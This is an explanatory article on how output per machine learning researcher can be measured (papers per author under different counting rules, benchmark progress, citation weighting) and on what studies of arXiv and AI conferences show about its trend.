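# Output per machine learning researcher as research tools improved

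## What does output per researcher mean?

Output per researcher is the amount of research a field produces divided by the number of people who produce it. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, both numbers have grown quickly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the tenfold rise slightly overstates the growth.) The number of authors also grew, so the paper count alone does not show whether a typical researcher produces more than a decade ago.

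Improvements in research tools give some reason to expect output per researcher to have risen. Graphics processors became the usual hardware for training neural networks after 2012, and frameworks that compute a network's derivatives automatically became standard with TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (about 2017). By Coakley and colleagues' count, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Pretrained models, which researchers adapt to a new task instead of training a model from scratch, became common in language research after 2018. Language-model assistants came last, with GitHub Copilot in 2021 and ChatGPT in late 2022.

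Output per researcher can mean any of three quantities. Papers per person is the easiest to measure. Citation-weighted papers per person counts frequently cited papers more heavily. Technical progress per person is the improvement in what machine learning systems can do, divided by the number of people who worked on it. An argument that switches between these measures can reach a wrong conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct.

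### Papers per person

Most machine learning papers have several authors, so counting papers per person requires a rule for assigning credit. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer science papers from 2010 to 2025, defines three. Whole counting credits every coauthor with one full paper. Fractional counting divides one paper equally among its coauthors, so each author of a four-author paper receives a quarter. First-author counting credits the whole paper to the first author listed. The study's averages are over active authors, meaning people with at least one paper in the source and year being counted.

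An exact relation ties whole counting to fractional counting. Take the papers of one year and call their number P. Call the number of active authors A, and let H be the total number of author appearances, which is what one gets by adding up the length of every author list. Then:

- whole-count output per author is W = H / A
- mean team size is n = H / P
- fractional output per author is Q = P / A, because each paper hands out exactly one unit of credit.

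Dividing W by n cancels H and leaves P / A, so Q = W / n. In words, fractional output per author equals whole-count output per author divided by mean team size. This holds for any set of papers. People can therefore appear on more papers every year while their fractional output falls, provided that mean team size grows faster than the number of papers per author.

Suppose ten people write one solo paper each. Some years later, the same ten work in five pairs, and each pair writes two papers. Each person's publication list now grows twice as fast, but the field still produces ten papers in total. The last column of the table adds one student to each of those ten papers.

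| | Ten solo authors | Five pairs | Pairs, plus a student on each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (P) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active authors (A) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Author appearances (H) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Mean team size (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole-count output per author (W) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fractional output per author (Q) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The move to pairs doubles whole-count output but does not change fractional output. Adding the students halves fractional output, although the original ten are on as many papers as before. If the students had previously done the same work without being listed as authors, the research itself has not changed.

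First-author counts also depend on how coauthors order their names. If the partners in each pair take turns as first author, every person has one first-author paper. If the same partner always goes first, five people have two each and five have none, so the average is one if the five with none are counted and two if they are left out. Li and colleagues leave them out and divide by the number of people who were first author at least once.

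Specialists in publication statistics have argued for decades over which counting rule to prefer. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) notes that most analyses use whole counting, but favors fractional counting for many purposes. Fractional counting's equal shares can badly misstate who did what on a given paper, but the study argues that such errors tend to cancel over many papers, and that whole counting also gives every coauthor the same weight. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) explains that whole counting also makes the national totals sum to more papers than the world published.

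The cancelling argument is weaker for a trend over time than for a snapshot. If the extra people on today's author lists mostly made small contributions, splitting credit equally gives too little to those who did most of the work, and the error grows every year. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, object to splitting credit for a different reason. They found that papers at top conferences tend to have more authors than others in the same subfield, and suggest that hiring committees should magnify the credit for influential joint work instead of dividing it. That is a reasonable way to judge a person, but it doesn't help measure a field's total output, because a paper with five authors still counts as one paper.

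None of the rules solves a problem with counting only active authors. Someone who publishes nothing in a given year drops out of that year's denominator, so whole-count output per active author can never fall below one. Suppose ten people each write a solo paper every other year, with five publishing in any one year. If a new tool lets all ten publish one every year, papers and active authors both double, and output per active author stays at one even though each person's output has doubled. Annual averages can therefore miss a real gain that only tracking the same people over several years will show.

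### Weighting by citations

A plain count gives the same weight to a paper that changed the field and a paper nobody read. Blackburn and colleagues state that the volume of research is not a proxy for its quality, and that high output is not a sign of low quality either. Citation weighting is meant to correct this equal treatment by counting each paper in proportion to its citations, usually adjusted for field and year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. If the average paper in a given field and year has 20 citations, a paper with 30 counts as 1.5 and a paper with 10 as 0.5.

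The weights can be combined with any of the counting rules. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024), a study of academic careers, similarly weights papers by journal prestige and uses four measures of output, whole and fractional counts, each with and without the weighting. Adjusting for field and year, however, fixes the average weight at one within each field and year, so the adjusted figure shows which researchers gained on their colleagues but not whether the whole field's papers became more valuable.

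### Benchmarks as a measure of progress

Unlike most sciences, machine learning has a long public record of scores on fixed tests. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric summarizes a system's successes and failures in one number. The state of the art is the best score so far.

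ImageNet is the standard example. Its most widely used version has over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and a model has to name the right class for images it did not see in training. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a lower error rate as progress on that task. The best accuracy rose almost every year from 2012, according to *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021).

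The practice goes back to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Raji and colleagues trace it to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency. They promoted what became the Common Task Framework, in which competitors use public training data to attempt the same prediction task and a referee scores their entries. Researchers who used to see new results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Public leaderboards later took over much of the referee's role. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the state of the art.

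That habit is why a benchmark score can serve as a measure of output. Everyone computes the score in the same way, each result has a date, and the score does not depend on how many papers came out of the work or how many people were listed as authors. The measure is also fairly reliable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites work in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Models kept their ranking on the new tests but not their accuracy scores, so benchmark records are more trustworthy for showing which model was better than for showing by how much.

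Measuring output per researcher requires quantifying progress, and two valid scales can give opposite trends. Suppose a team cuts the error rate on a benchmark from 10% to 8%, and years later a team of the same size cuts it from 2% to 1%. Progress per person has halved in percentage points, but as a share of the remaining error it has risen from a fifth to a half, which is two and a half times as much.

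Better scores come from more computing power as well as from better ideas, so some studies instead measure algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for narrow, practical tasks, but argue that no finite dataset can measure "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. They repeat the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many people had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology. A benchmark curve is best read as progress on the task in the dataset, and judging how far that progress carries over to other tasks requires separate evidence.

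### Who counts as a researcher?

All three quantities are divided by a number of people, and nobody has a good count of those people. The count usually comes from author lists. The most familiar problem with these lists is that one person can appear under two spellings, or two people under one, but this has little effect on the total. Cleaning and matching the names lowered Li and colleagues' count of computer science authors in 2025 by 1.4%.

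Contributors who are not listed as authors are a bigger problem. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) used a trained model to match the authors listed on scientific articles with the developer accounts in the articles' code repositories. It found at least one code contributor who was not an author in 28.6% of the articles. Most of the sample came from Papers with Code, a site that linked preprints to software, so the figure applies fairly directly to machine learning. It may be somewhat high, because any author the model failed to match would be counted as a non-author.

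Author lists also include many people who do research only briefly. To exclude people who publish once and students who stop publishing after their degree, Blackburn and colleagues also report results for "established" authors, whose papers span at least five calendar years. The drawback is that the excluded students do much of the work.

Official statistics define researchers by their jobs. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international handbook for research statistics, distinguishes researchers from technicians and support staff and discusses doctoral and master's students separately. Its definition of researchers, which the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (2023) reproduces, covers professionals who create new knowledge, including those who improve software. An engineer who makes a training framework faster could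 therefore count as a researcher without writing a paper. The handbook counts researchers both by headcount and in full-time equivalents, so a lecturer who spends a quarter of normal working hours on research is one researcher by the first measure and a quarter of one by the second. An author count would include that lecturer as one researcher in any year they published a paper and omit them in other years.

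Job titles do little to show who counts as a researcher at the companies that build the largest models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering", and that all its papers have engineers among the authors. An earlier recruitment page, *Join the team*, gave research and engineering hires the same title.

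Much of what such staff do never becomes a paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia, and the developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Author counts therefore cover the people who produce papers fairly well, but they increasingly miss the people who produce the best benchmark scores. The same report gives 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, from a dataset that draws on models and data repositories as well as publications but leaves out China.

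### Why the three quantities can part

A tool can speed up the writing of papers without speeding up discovery. An assistant that drafts text and tidies code reduces the work needed to publish a paper, whatever the value of its result, so papers per researcher can rise while benchmark progress per researcher stays the same. Counting citations instead only partly corrects for this, because more papers also means more reference lists.

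In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that production in science as a whole has soared while most indicators of progress point to a slowdown, and that AI could widen the gap. They cite a study in which scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers than their peers and received three times as many citations, while the fields that adopted AI narrowed their range of topics. The comparison does not show that AI caused the extra papers, since the adopters may already have been more productive. The letter's evidence of a slowdown also does not come from machine learning, where benchmark scores kept rising.

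Papers per person can also understate progress. When a company stops publishing, its staff may advance the state of the art every few months without adding to the paper count.

Discovery can also slow down while every task gets faster. Suppose a researcher runs one experiment a month and needs ten to find an improvement. Better software doubles the pace to two a month, but by then the easy ideas have run out and the next improvement takes forty experiments. The researcher runs twice as many experiments, and perhaps writes twice as many papers, but now waits twenty months for an improvement instead of ten. The tools have improved, but economists who study growth would record a fall in research productivity, their term for the growth rate of a technology relative to the research effort behind it.

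## Do machine learning researchers publish more papers each than they used to?

Machine learning researchers put their names on more papers a year than they did around 2010, but teams have grown even faster, so the field publishes slightly fewer papers per author. The same thing happened in computer science as a whole before deep learning became popular. Blackburn and colleagues studied the proceedings of conferences and workshops sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, between 1990 and 2012. The number of papers a year rose from 2,650 to 14,521, and the number of authors from 4,865 to 35,725.

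The average author appeared on 1.2 papers in 1990 and 1.4 in 2012, a rise of 0.7% a year. Established authors, who had longer publishing records, went from 1.4 papers to 1.7. Even the most prolific authors increased their output by less than 2% a year. The average number of authors per paper rose from 2.1 to 3.4. If credit for each paper is split equally among its authors, the average author's output fell by about a quarter, from 0.54 papers in 1990 to 0.41 in 2012, and the median author's fell from half a paper to a third.

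Blackburn and colleagues offer possible reasons for the larger teams. Some projects, such as a suite of test programs that took 20 authors to build, need more people than they used to. Advisers may also take a larger part in their students' research, or get credit more often for the part they always had.

The ACM does not sponsor the main machine learning conferences, so these figures are only a rough guide to the field. The closest match in the data is the ACM's data mining group, where the number of papers grew by 15% a year from 1999 to 2012 and the number of authors by 17%.

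### Papers and authors since 2010

Li and colleagues extended the record to 2025. Their main source is arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. It holds 852,481 computer science papers from 2010 to 2025, and 542,584 of them carry at least one of eight AI-related labels, such as machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language. Li and colleagues compared the results with DBLP, an index that lists about 5.1 million formal computer science publications for the same years, and with submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. The ICLR data include rejected papers, so they are not limited by how many papers the conference accepted.

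To separate growth in authors from growth in output per author, the study writes the number of papers as active authors times fractional output per author (P = A × Q). If authors triple and average output doubles, papers grow sixfold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

log P = log A + log Q

In the example, the number of authors accounts for log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the growth, and output per author accounts for the remaining 39%. A factor's share can exceed 100% if the other factor shrinks.

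The study's growth rates imply that the AI categories had about 42 times as many papers a year in 2023–2025 as in 2010–2012, and about 46 times as many authors. Growth in the number of authors accounts for 102.7% of the growth in papers, and a decline in fractional output per author offsets the extra 2.7%. When each paper is credited only to its first author, growth in the number of authors accounts for 97.4%. The table gives the changes in papers per author and team size, with the same comparison for other fields and sources.

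| Papers | Period | Whole-count output per author | Mean team size | Fractional output per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI categories on arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| All computer science on arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
| Mathematics on arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +3.7% | +25.4% | −17.3% |
| Physics on arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +17.7% | +55.4% | −24.3% |
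| DBLP | 2010 to 2023 | +9.9% | +34.8% | −18.5% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | +37.3% | +43.7% | −4.5% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For the AI categories, 1.695 divided by 1.872 is 0.905, a fall of 9.5%. In computer science as a whole, the average number of papers per author rose from 1.54 to 2.36 a year, while the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.64 to 4.75.

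Fractional output fell in every row, but it fell least in the two rows closest to machine learning. Relative to mathematicians, who had less use for graphics processors and pretrained models, authors in the AI categories gained about 9% over thirteen years. Better tools could explain a gain of that size, but so could computer scientists posting more of their work on arXiv. The share of DBLP authors with a preprint there rose by 25 percentage points between 2010 and 2023. An author who used to post one paper in three and now posts all of them looks three times as productive in the arXiv data without writing any more.

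This change in habits also helps explain why computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold from 2010 to 2023 while formal publications in DBLP only doubled. In both sources, though, the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers. The same was true at ICLR, where submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025 and the number of people submitting grew 25-fold.

After ChatGPT came out, growth in computer science papers on arXiv still came mostly from having more authors. From 2022 to 2025, growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the increase under fractional counting and 91.1% under first-author counting. The figures differ because adding coauthors reduces each author's fractional credit but doesn't change first-author credit. Output per first author accounted for the other 8.9%, compared with 0.9% of the growth between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023.

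Mean annual first-author output rose by 0.086 papers between 2021 and 2025, a real but small increase. Because this average is never below one, the increase must be less than 9%. The decomposition cannot show whether language models caused it.

The decomposition also does not show that tools contributed little to the growth in papers. A hospital researcher who can now adapt a pretrained model with a few lines of code might publish a first machine learning paper, which would add one to the number of authors. If better tools mostly brought new people into the field, their effect would appear as growth in authors, and average output might even fall.

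### Why the average stood still while continuing authors wrote more

Annual averages compare different sets of people, and in computer science the set changes quickly. More than half of the authors who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025. Li and colleagues sorted everyone active in either year into four groups. Multiplying each group's size by its average output gives the totals in the last two columns.

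| Group | Authors | Fractional papers each, 2021 | Fractional papers each, 2025 | Total papers, 2021 | Total papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing (active in both years) | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 47,589 | 67,264 |
| Inactive in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | 29,938 | – |
| New entrants (first paper after 2021) | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | – | 66,888 |
| Returning (first paper before 2021, none in 2021) | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | – | 18,031 |
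| Everyone active in 2021 | 155,620 | 0.498 | – | 77,527 | – |
| Everyone active in 2025 | 308,583 | – | 0.493 | – | 152,183 |

The numbers of authors and papers both nearly doubled, and papers per author fell by 1%, from 0.498 to 0.493. But continuing authors raised their output by 41.3%.

The average stayed flat because continuing authors fell from 44% of active authors in 2021 to 22% in 2025. The other authors produced much less, averaging 0.342 papers in 2021 and 0.353 in 2025. Output therefore rose in both groups while the overall average did not, an example of Simpson's paradox. If continuing authors had stayed at their 2021 average of 0.699 papers, the overall average in 2025 would have been 0.429, 14% below its 2021 level.

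New entrants supplied almost as many papers in 2025 as continuing authors did, but there were three times as many new entrants. They averaged 0.328 papers each, roughly one person's share of a paper with three authors, and many had less. Li and colleagues put authors with under a quarter of a paper into a low-output tier. About 90% of the people in that tier in 2025 had just one computer science paper that year, written by a team of five or more.

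Roughly three-quarters of these entrants, who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024, had already published elsewhere. The largest group had published in computer science. Of the 26,104 who came from other fields in 2024, about 40% came from the life sciences and medicine and 35% from engineering. A biologist who writes six papers a year and helps with one on computer vision is credited in this data with a fraction of one paper. The low average among entrants is therefore a poor measure of their total output.

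Many authors also leave soon after they start. Of people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022, 71% of those with an experienced coauthor published another within three years, compared with 52% of those whose coauthors were all newcomers. Experienced coauthors may help beginners stay, or promising beginners may be better at finding experienced coauthors. Either way, a field that recruits this fast will always have many authors with one or two papers, and their number depends on the rate of recruitment as well as on how productive researchers are.

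### How much of the 41% gain is a change in productivity?

The 41.3% gain among continuing authors is the best sign in the arXiv data that individual researchers now produce more. But these authors are a selected group, and they were four years further into their careers in 2025. If continuing authors also gained 40% over an earlier four-year period, such as 2017 to 2021, the recent figure would only show how careers normally develop. Li and colleagues do not report an earlier figure, so their study cannot show whether 41.3% is unusual.

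Experience probably explains a good part of it. In 2021, 47% of authors in their first year on arXiv were in the low-output tier, compared with 20% of those who had started at least four years earlier. Some of that difference arises because unproductive authors drop out, and some presumably because people build up projects, students and collaborators. Many of the continuing authors had just started in 2021, and by 2025 all of them had at least four years' experience on the server.

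The comparison also includes only people who were still publishing in 2025. In 2021 they already averaged twice as many papers as the people who would be gone by 2025 (0.699 against 0.342). Excluding anyone whose output fell to zero in 2025 removes the largest declines from the average.

The table can also be used to check the gain without selecting for authors who kept publishing. Everyone who had posted a computer science paper on arXiv by the end of 2021, including those who later stopped, produced a combined 77,527 papers in 2021, measured in fractional credit. In 2025, those from this group who were still active, or active again, produced 67,264 + 18,031 = 85,295 papers, a gain of 10%. This is about a quarter of the gain among continuing authors.

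The 10% figure is biased in the opposite direction. A fixed population loses people every year to retirement and other jobs, and this one includes everyone who started in 2021, all of whom by definition published that year. Its total output could rise only if those who stayed published enough additional papers to make up for those who left. Without an earlier period for comparison, it is still unclear whether they usually do.

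Other results in the study make it harder to attribute the whole gain to career progression. Li and colleagues ranked authors by their output in 2018–2020, divided them into twenty equal groups, and followed those still publishing. Mean first-author output rose between 2021 and 2025 in all twenty groups, and by nearly half in the top group. Experience alone would not obviously produce such a rise, because researchers often appear as first author less once they become supervisors and their students take that place. Selecting people for high output would not obviously produce it either, because groups selected that way tend to fall back toward the average later. However, the comparison leaves out people who stopped writing as first authors, and they may be the ones who became supervisors.

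Comparing authors with similar experience suggests the opposite for people with little output. Among authors at least four years past their first arXiv paper, the share in the low-output tier, meaning they had credit for less than a quarter of a paper that year, rose from 20% in 2021 to 27% in 2025. Larger teams account for much of this rise, as they do for the tier as a whole. The most productive authors moved further ahead over the same period.

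### A widening gap between authors

The average gain among continuing authors poorly describes what most of them experienced. Of the 5% of authors with the most first-author papers in 2018–2020, some were first authors in both 2021 and 2025. This group's mean first-author output rose by about a third, but its median stayed at two papers a year. Output at the ninetieth percentile rose by two-thirds. Members whose output increased gained about twice as many papers as the others lost.

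Fractional counting gives a similar result for the top 5%. The mean rose by about a third and the median by less than a tenth, and 43% of these authors produced less in 2025 than in 2021. A tool that helped everyone equally would have raised the median about as much as the mean.

About nine-tenths of the increase in variance, a standard measure of spread, arose among authors who had produced similar amounts in 2018–2020, so past output did not predict well who would pull ahead. Little of the increase came from productive authors moving further ahead of unproductive ones. The Gini coefficient, which runs from zero when everyone has the same output to nearly one when a single person has it all, rose within all twenty groups.

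Li and colleagues found that, across all active authors, both variance and the Gini coefficient rose more between 2021 and 2025 than in any other four-year period since 2010. Because it includes earlier periods, this comparison is stronger evidence that something changed in these years than the 41.3% gain is. Unequal access to computing power or the best AI models, or differences in skill at using them, could have caused the rise, but the study did not test these explanations.

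In the same data, 2,512 people had more than four papers each in fractional credit in 2025, which usually means appearing on many more. They were 0.8% of active authors and received 11% of all credit. Working backward from the changes the study reports gives a share of about 7% for authors above the same threshold in 2021. Everyone else's contribution to the average fell from 0.463 papers per active author to 0.437.

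People who had been below the threshold in 2021 produced well over half of this top tier's output in 2025. Some of the tier's members may be two people with the same name counted as one. A few hundred such errors would barely change the total of 308,583 authors, but they would matter much more among the 2,512 in the top tier.

Conference papers are also increasingly concentrated among prolific authors. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers 87,137 papers from eleven AI conferences between 2014 and 2023. At NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, more than 250 of over 13,000 authors had at least five papers in 2023. At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, more than 250 authors had at least five in 2024. One person published over 80 papers across the eleven conferences in 2023.

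About 1% of the authors at CVPR 2023 were on more than half of its papers. For comparison, Blackburn and colleagues found that the most prolific 1% of established authors were on 9.7% of ACM papers in 2012.

Prolific authors can be on half the papers without producing half the research. A laboratory head who is one of six authors on each of ten papers receives fractional credit for only 1.7. Larger teams also make a paper more likely to include at least one prolific author, even if nobody writes more. And a fixed threshold of five papers becomes easier to reach as a conference grows and accepts more work that researchers might once have sent elsewhere. The CVPR figure is therefore best read as showing how many papers pass through a few large laboratories. Azad and Banu themselves doubt that one person can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference in one year.

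Conference rules also affect the numbers. IJCAI, a general AI conference, allows each author at most eight submissions a year, and prolific authors were on less than 3% of its recent papers. Azad and Banu credit the limit with keeping the conference's size stable while the others grew. The limit may not have reduced anyone's total output, since an author who reaches it can send more papers to other conferences.

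Output per author may have risen more sharply since the end of Li and colleagues' data. Writing on behalf of arXiv, Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that open repositories are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, but gives no figure. arXiv received 20,569 papers in all fields in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. From October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting a large number of low-quality papers (quoted in Gault, 2026).

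Those authors cannot account for the whole surge. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new limit. With a limit of two papers each, that takes at least 21,076 submitters. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, though, so a prolific author's colleagues can submit on their behalf. Output per author could also have started rising after 2025, which would make the nearly constant average of 2021 to 2025 out of date.

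### Why papers per professor doubled

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that the "per-author" publication rate in AI more than doubled within a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. In other areas of computer science, the rate stayed fairly stable at less than half the AI level. If the trend continues, they expect the AI rate to exceed six papers a year by 2030.

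This calculation counts professors rather than all authors. Chen and colleagues used data from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their faculty's publications at selected conferences. For AI, it uses thirteen conferences, including NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR. They divide the number of publications by the number of "effective faculties", in which a professor who works in several areas counts as a fraction of a person in each. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and company researchers do much of the work behind these papers, but the denominator excludes them.

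A simple relation connects this rate to papers per author:

papers per professor = papers per author × authors per professor

Papers per professor could double without any change in papers per author if each professor worked with twice as many students and outside collaborators. Chen and colleagues find that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled over the decade. Papers per professor also doubled, so the number of papers must have grown roughly fourfold. For papers per author to stay constant, the number of authors would also have had to grow fourfold, which is plausible given that the number of people submitting to ICLR alone rose 25-fold in eight years.

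Professors had been taking on more students. According to Blackburn and colleagues, 104 North American computing departments awarded 670 doctorates in 2003 and 1,404 in 2014, while their faculty grew only from 2,714 to 3,176. The number of new doctorates per professor therefore rose from about 0.25 a year to 0.44. Students usually have to publish to graduate, so this increase alone would raise the number of papers per professor.

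The fractional count of professors makes the level of 4.5 harder to interpret. A professor who publishes nine machine learning papers and one on computer networks may count as only half a person in AI. If more AI professors began working across several areas, the rate would rise without any change in their output. Chen and colleagues also do not specify whether a paper needs a professor among its authors to be counted. If it does not, a paper written entirely at a company raises the rate for professors.

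The two studies' results therefore differ mainly because they count different people. Chen and colleagues set out to describe the pressure on people who run academic laboratories, and papers per professor is a reasonable measure of that. A professor may well supervise more projects at once because software and shared code have made each one easier to start. But the students and collaborators who carry out those projects are researchers too, and the doubling disappears when they are counted.

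## Does output per researcher look different when papers are weighted by citations?

Weighting papers by citations does not show whether the average machine learning researcher produces more. The average number of citations per author depends mainly on how fast the field is growing and how many references each paper contains. Correcting for both leaves only the number of papers per author. No published series appears to track citation-weighted output per AI author over time. Citations are more useful for comparing papers or researchers from the same year.

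### How a citation weight is built

An analyst counts each paper's citations within a fixed window, such as five years from publication, divides that count by the average for the paper's field and year, and splits the result equally among the coauthors. If a paper with four authors gets three times the average, each author receives 0.75. An author's citation-weighted output for a year is the sum of these shares.

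The result depends on how the analyst defines a field. Blackburn and colleagues warn that comparing the citations of computer scientists in different subdisciplines is unsound, which is a reason to define fields narrowly. But if a new subfield becomes widely useful and all its papers attract more citations, a narrow definition hides that success, because each paper is compared only with others from the same subfield.

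Leaving out the adjustment for field and year causes a different problem, which specialists call citation inflation. Every citation a paper receives is a reference in some later paper, so the average number of citations per paper rises whenever there are more later papers or their reference lists get longer. The invented fields below illustrate this, assuming that each author writes one solo paper a year and every reference is to a paper from the previous year.

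| Invented figures | Small, stable field | Large, growing field |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and papers this year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Papers next year | 100 | 1,500 |
| References in each of next year's papers | 10 | 20 |
| Citations to this year's papers | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Raw citations per author | 10 | 30 |
| Citations per author, deflated by the number of citing papers | 10 | 2 |
| Citation weight per author, normalized by field and year | 1 | 1 |

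The number of raw citations per author triples in the example, although nothing in it makes any paper more important. Longer reference lists double the figure, and growth of 50% a year multiplies it by another 1.5. The field's size alone has no effect. If the large field stopped growing, its authors would average 20 citations each.

Both causes of inflation are strong in practice. Across all fields, the average reference list grew from 9 entries in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s, according to *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023). *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that in the journal *Nature* it grew from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020. The number of new papers in arXiv's AI categories grew by about a third a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. At that rate, a paper has 2.4 times as many new papers that might cite it three years after publication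 as in the year it came out.

A fixed window does not solve this. *The Memory of Science* (2016) points out that even when two papers' citations are counted at the same age, the later paper benefits because scientists were producing more citations by then. It recommends a deflator that makes each citation count for less in a year with more papers, similar to the price index economists use to compare wages from different decades.

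In the example, the large field has 15 times as many citing papers as the small one, so 30 citations count as 2. Deflated output per author therefore falls by 80%, again without any change in the research, because there are ten times as many authors and doubling the reference lists only doubles the deflated total. A deflator could also correct for longer lists, but *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) treats changes in their length as a real change in how much current knowledge authors need to cite.

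Full normalization removes both kinds of inflation, but it also fixes the average weight at one, so the weights of P papers always add up to P. Dividing by A active authors gives P / A, which is the fractional output per author from the previous section. Fully normalized citation-weighted output per author in the AI categories therefore fell by the same 9.5% as fractional paper output, and would have done so whatever the quality of the papers.

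Comparing AI papers with a wider group, such as all of computer science, would allow the AI average to change. An increase would mean that AI papers had gained citations relative to other computer science papers, perhaps because more people outside AI were using the work. But the average for the other areas would have to fall correspondingly, so this comparison could not show whether computer scientists as a whole had become more productive.

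### Citations at the main AI conferences

The most detailed citation record for AI is organized by paper rather than by researcher. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, collected 60,406 long papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL specialize in language research, AAAI and IJCAI cover AI broadly, and ICLR and NeurIPS focus on machine learning.

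The study introduces a measure called Quality-Quantity Elasticity (QQE):

QQE in year t = (C_t / C_(t−1)) / (N_t / N_(t−1))

Here N is the number of papers a conference accepted, and C is what the study calls its citation mass. A QQE above one means that citations grew faster than papers. QQE fell over time at all seven conferences. In eight of nine research areas, it was also significantly lower in years with more papers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the conferences' growth has brought diminishing returns in scholarly impact.

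The measure would fall even if the papers stayed equally influential. In the study's data, NAACL received 4,452 citations in 2017, when it did not meet, so C must include citations to papers from earlier years. The totals for ACL support this reading. Its yearly values of C add up to 392,274, and its papers had 488,499 citations when the data were collected, around October 2025. The difference of about 96,000 is close to the 93,298 citations recorded for 2024, as expected if C counts the citations that all ACL papers since 2014 received in a given year.

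QQE therefore compares the citations received by a growing collection of papers with the number of papers added that year. A conference that accepted 100 papers every year, each cited ten times a year from then on, would get 1,000 citations in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 3,000 in its third. Its QQE would be 2 in the second year, 1.5 in the third and 1.1 in the eleventh. If the number of accepted papers instead grew by 25% a year, QQE would fall to 1.02 by the eleventh year. At NeurIPS, which grew at about that rate, QQE fell from 2.0 in 2016 to 1.0 in 2024.

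QQE values below one are not clear evidence of weaker papers either. ICLR accepted 43% more papers in 2024 than in 2023 and received 32% more citations, which gives a QQE of 0.92. The additional papers enter the count immediately, but most of their citations come later. QQE is also negative in the study whenever a conference shrinks. ACL accepted 16% fewer papers in 2017 and received 70% more citations, so its QQE is −2.0, which looks like a sharp decline on a graph.

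Average citations per paper are easier to interpret, and they show no general decline. With a one-year citation window, ICLR's average peaked in 2016–2018. ACL's was high between 2017 and 2020, dipped in 2021 and rose again in 2022–2023 as large language models became popular, while AAAI's stayed flat. The later rise at ACL may partly reflect citation inflation, since interest in language models also led to many more new papers, which added to the total number of citations.

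A few highly cited papers also greatly raise these averages. Over the whole period, NAACL papers averaged 163 citations, but the median paper had 26. NAACL published BERT, one of the most cited papers in language research, in 2019, and that paper probably explains much of the difference. Average citations per author would be just as sensitive to a few highly cited papers.

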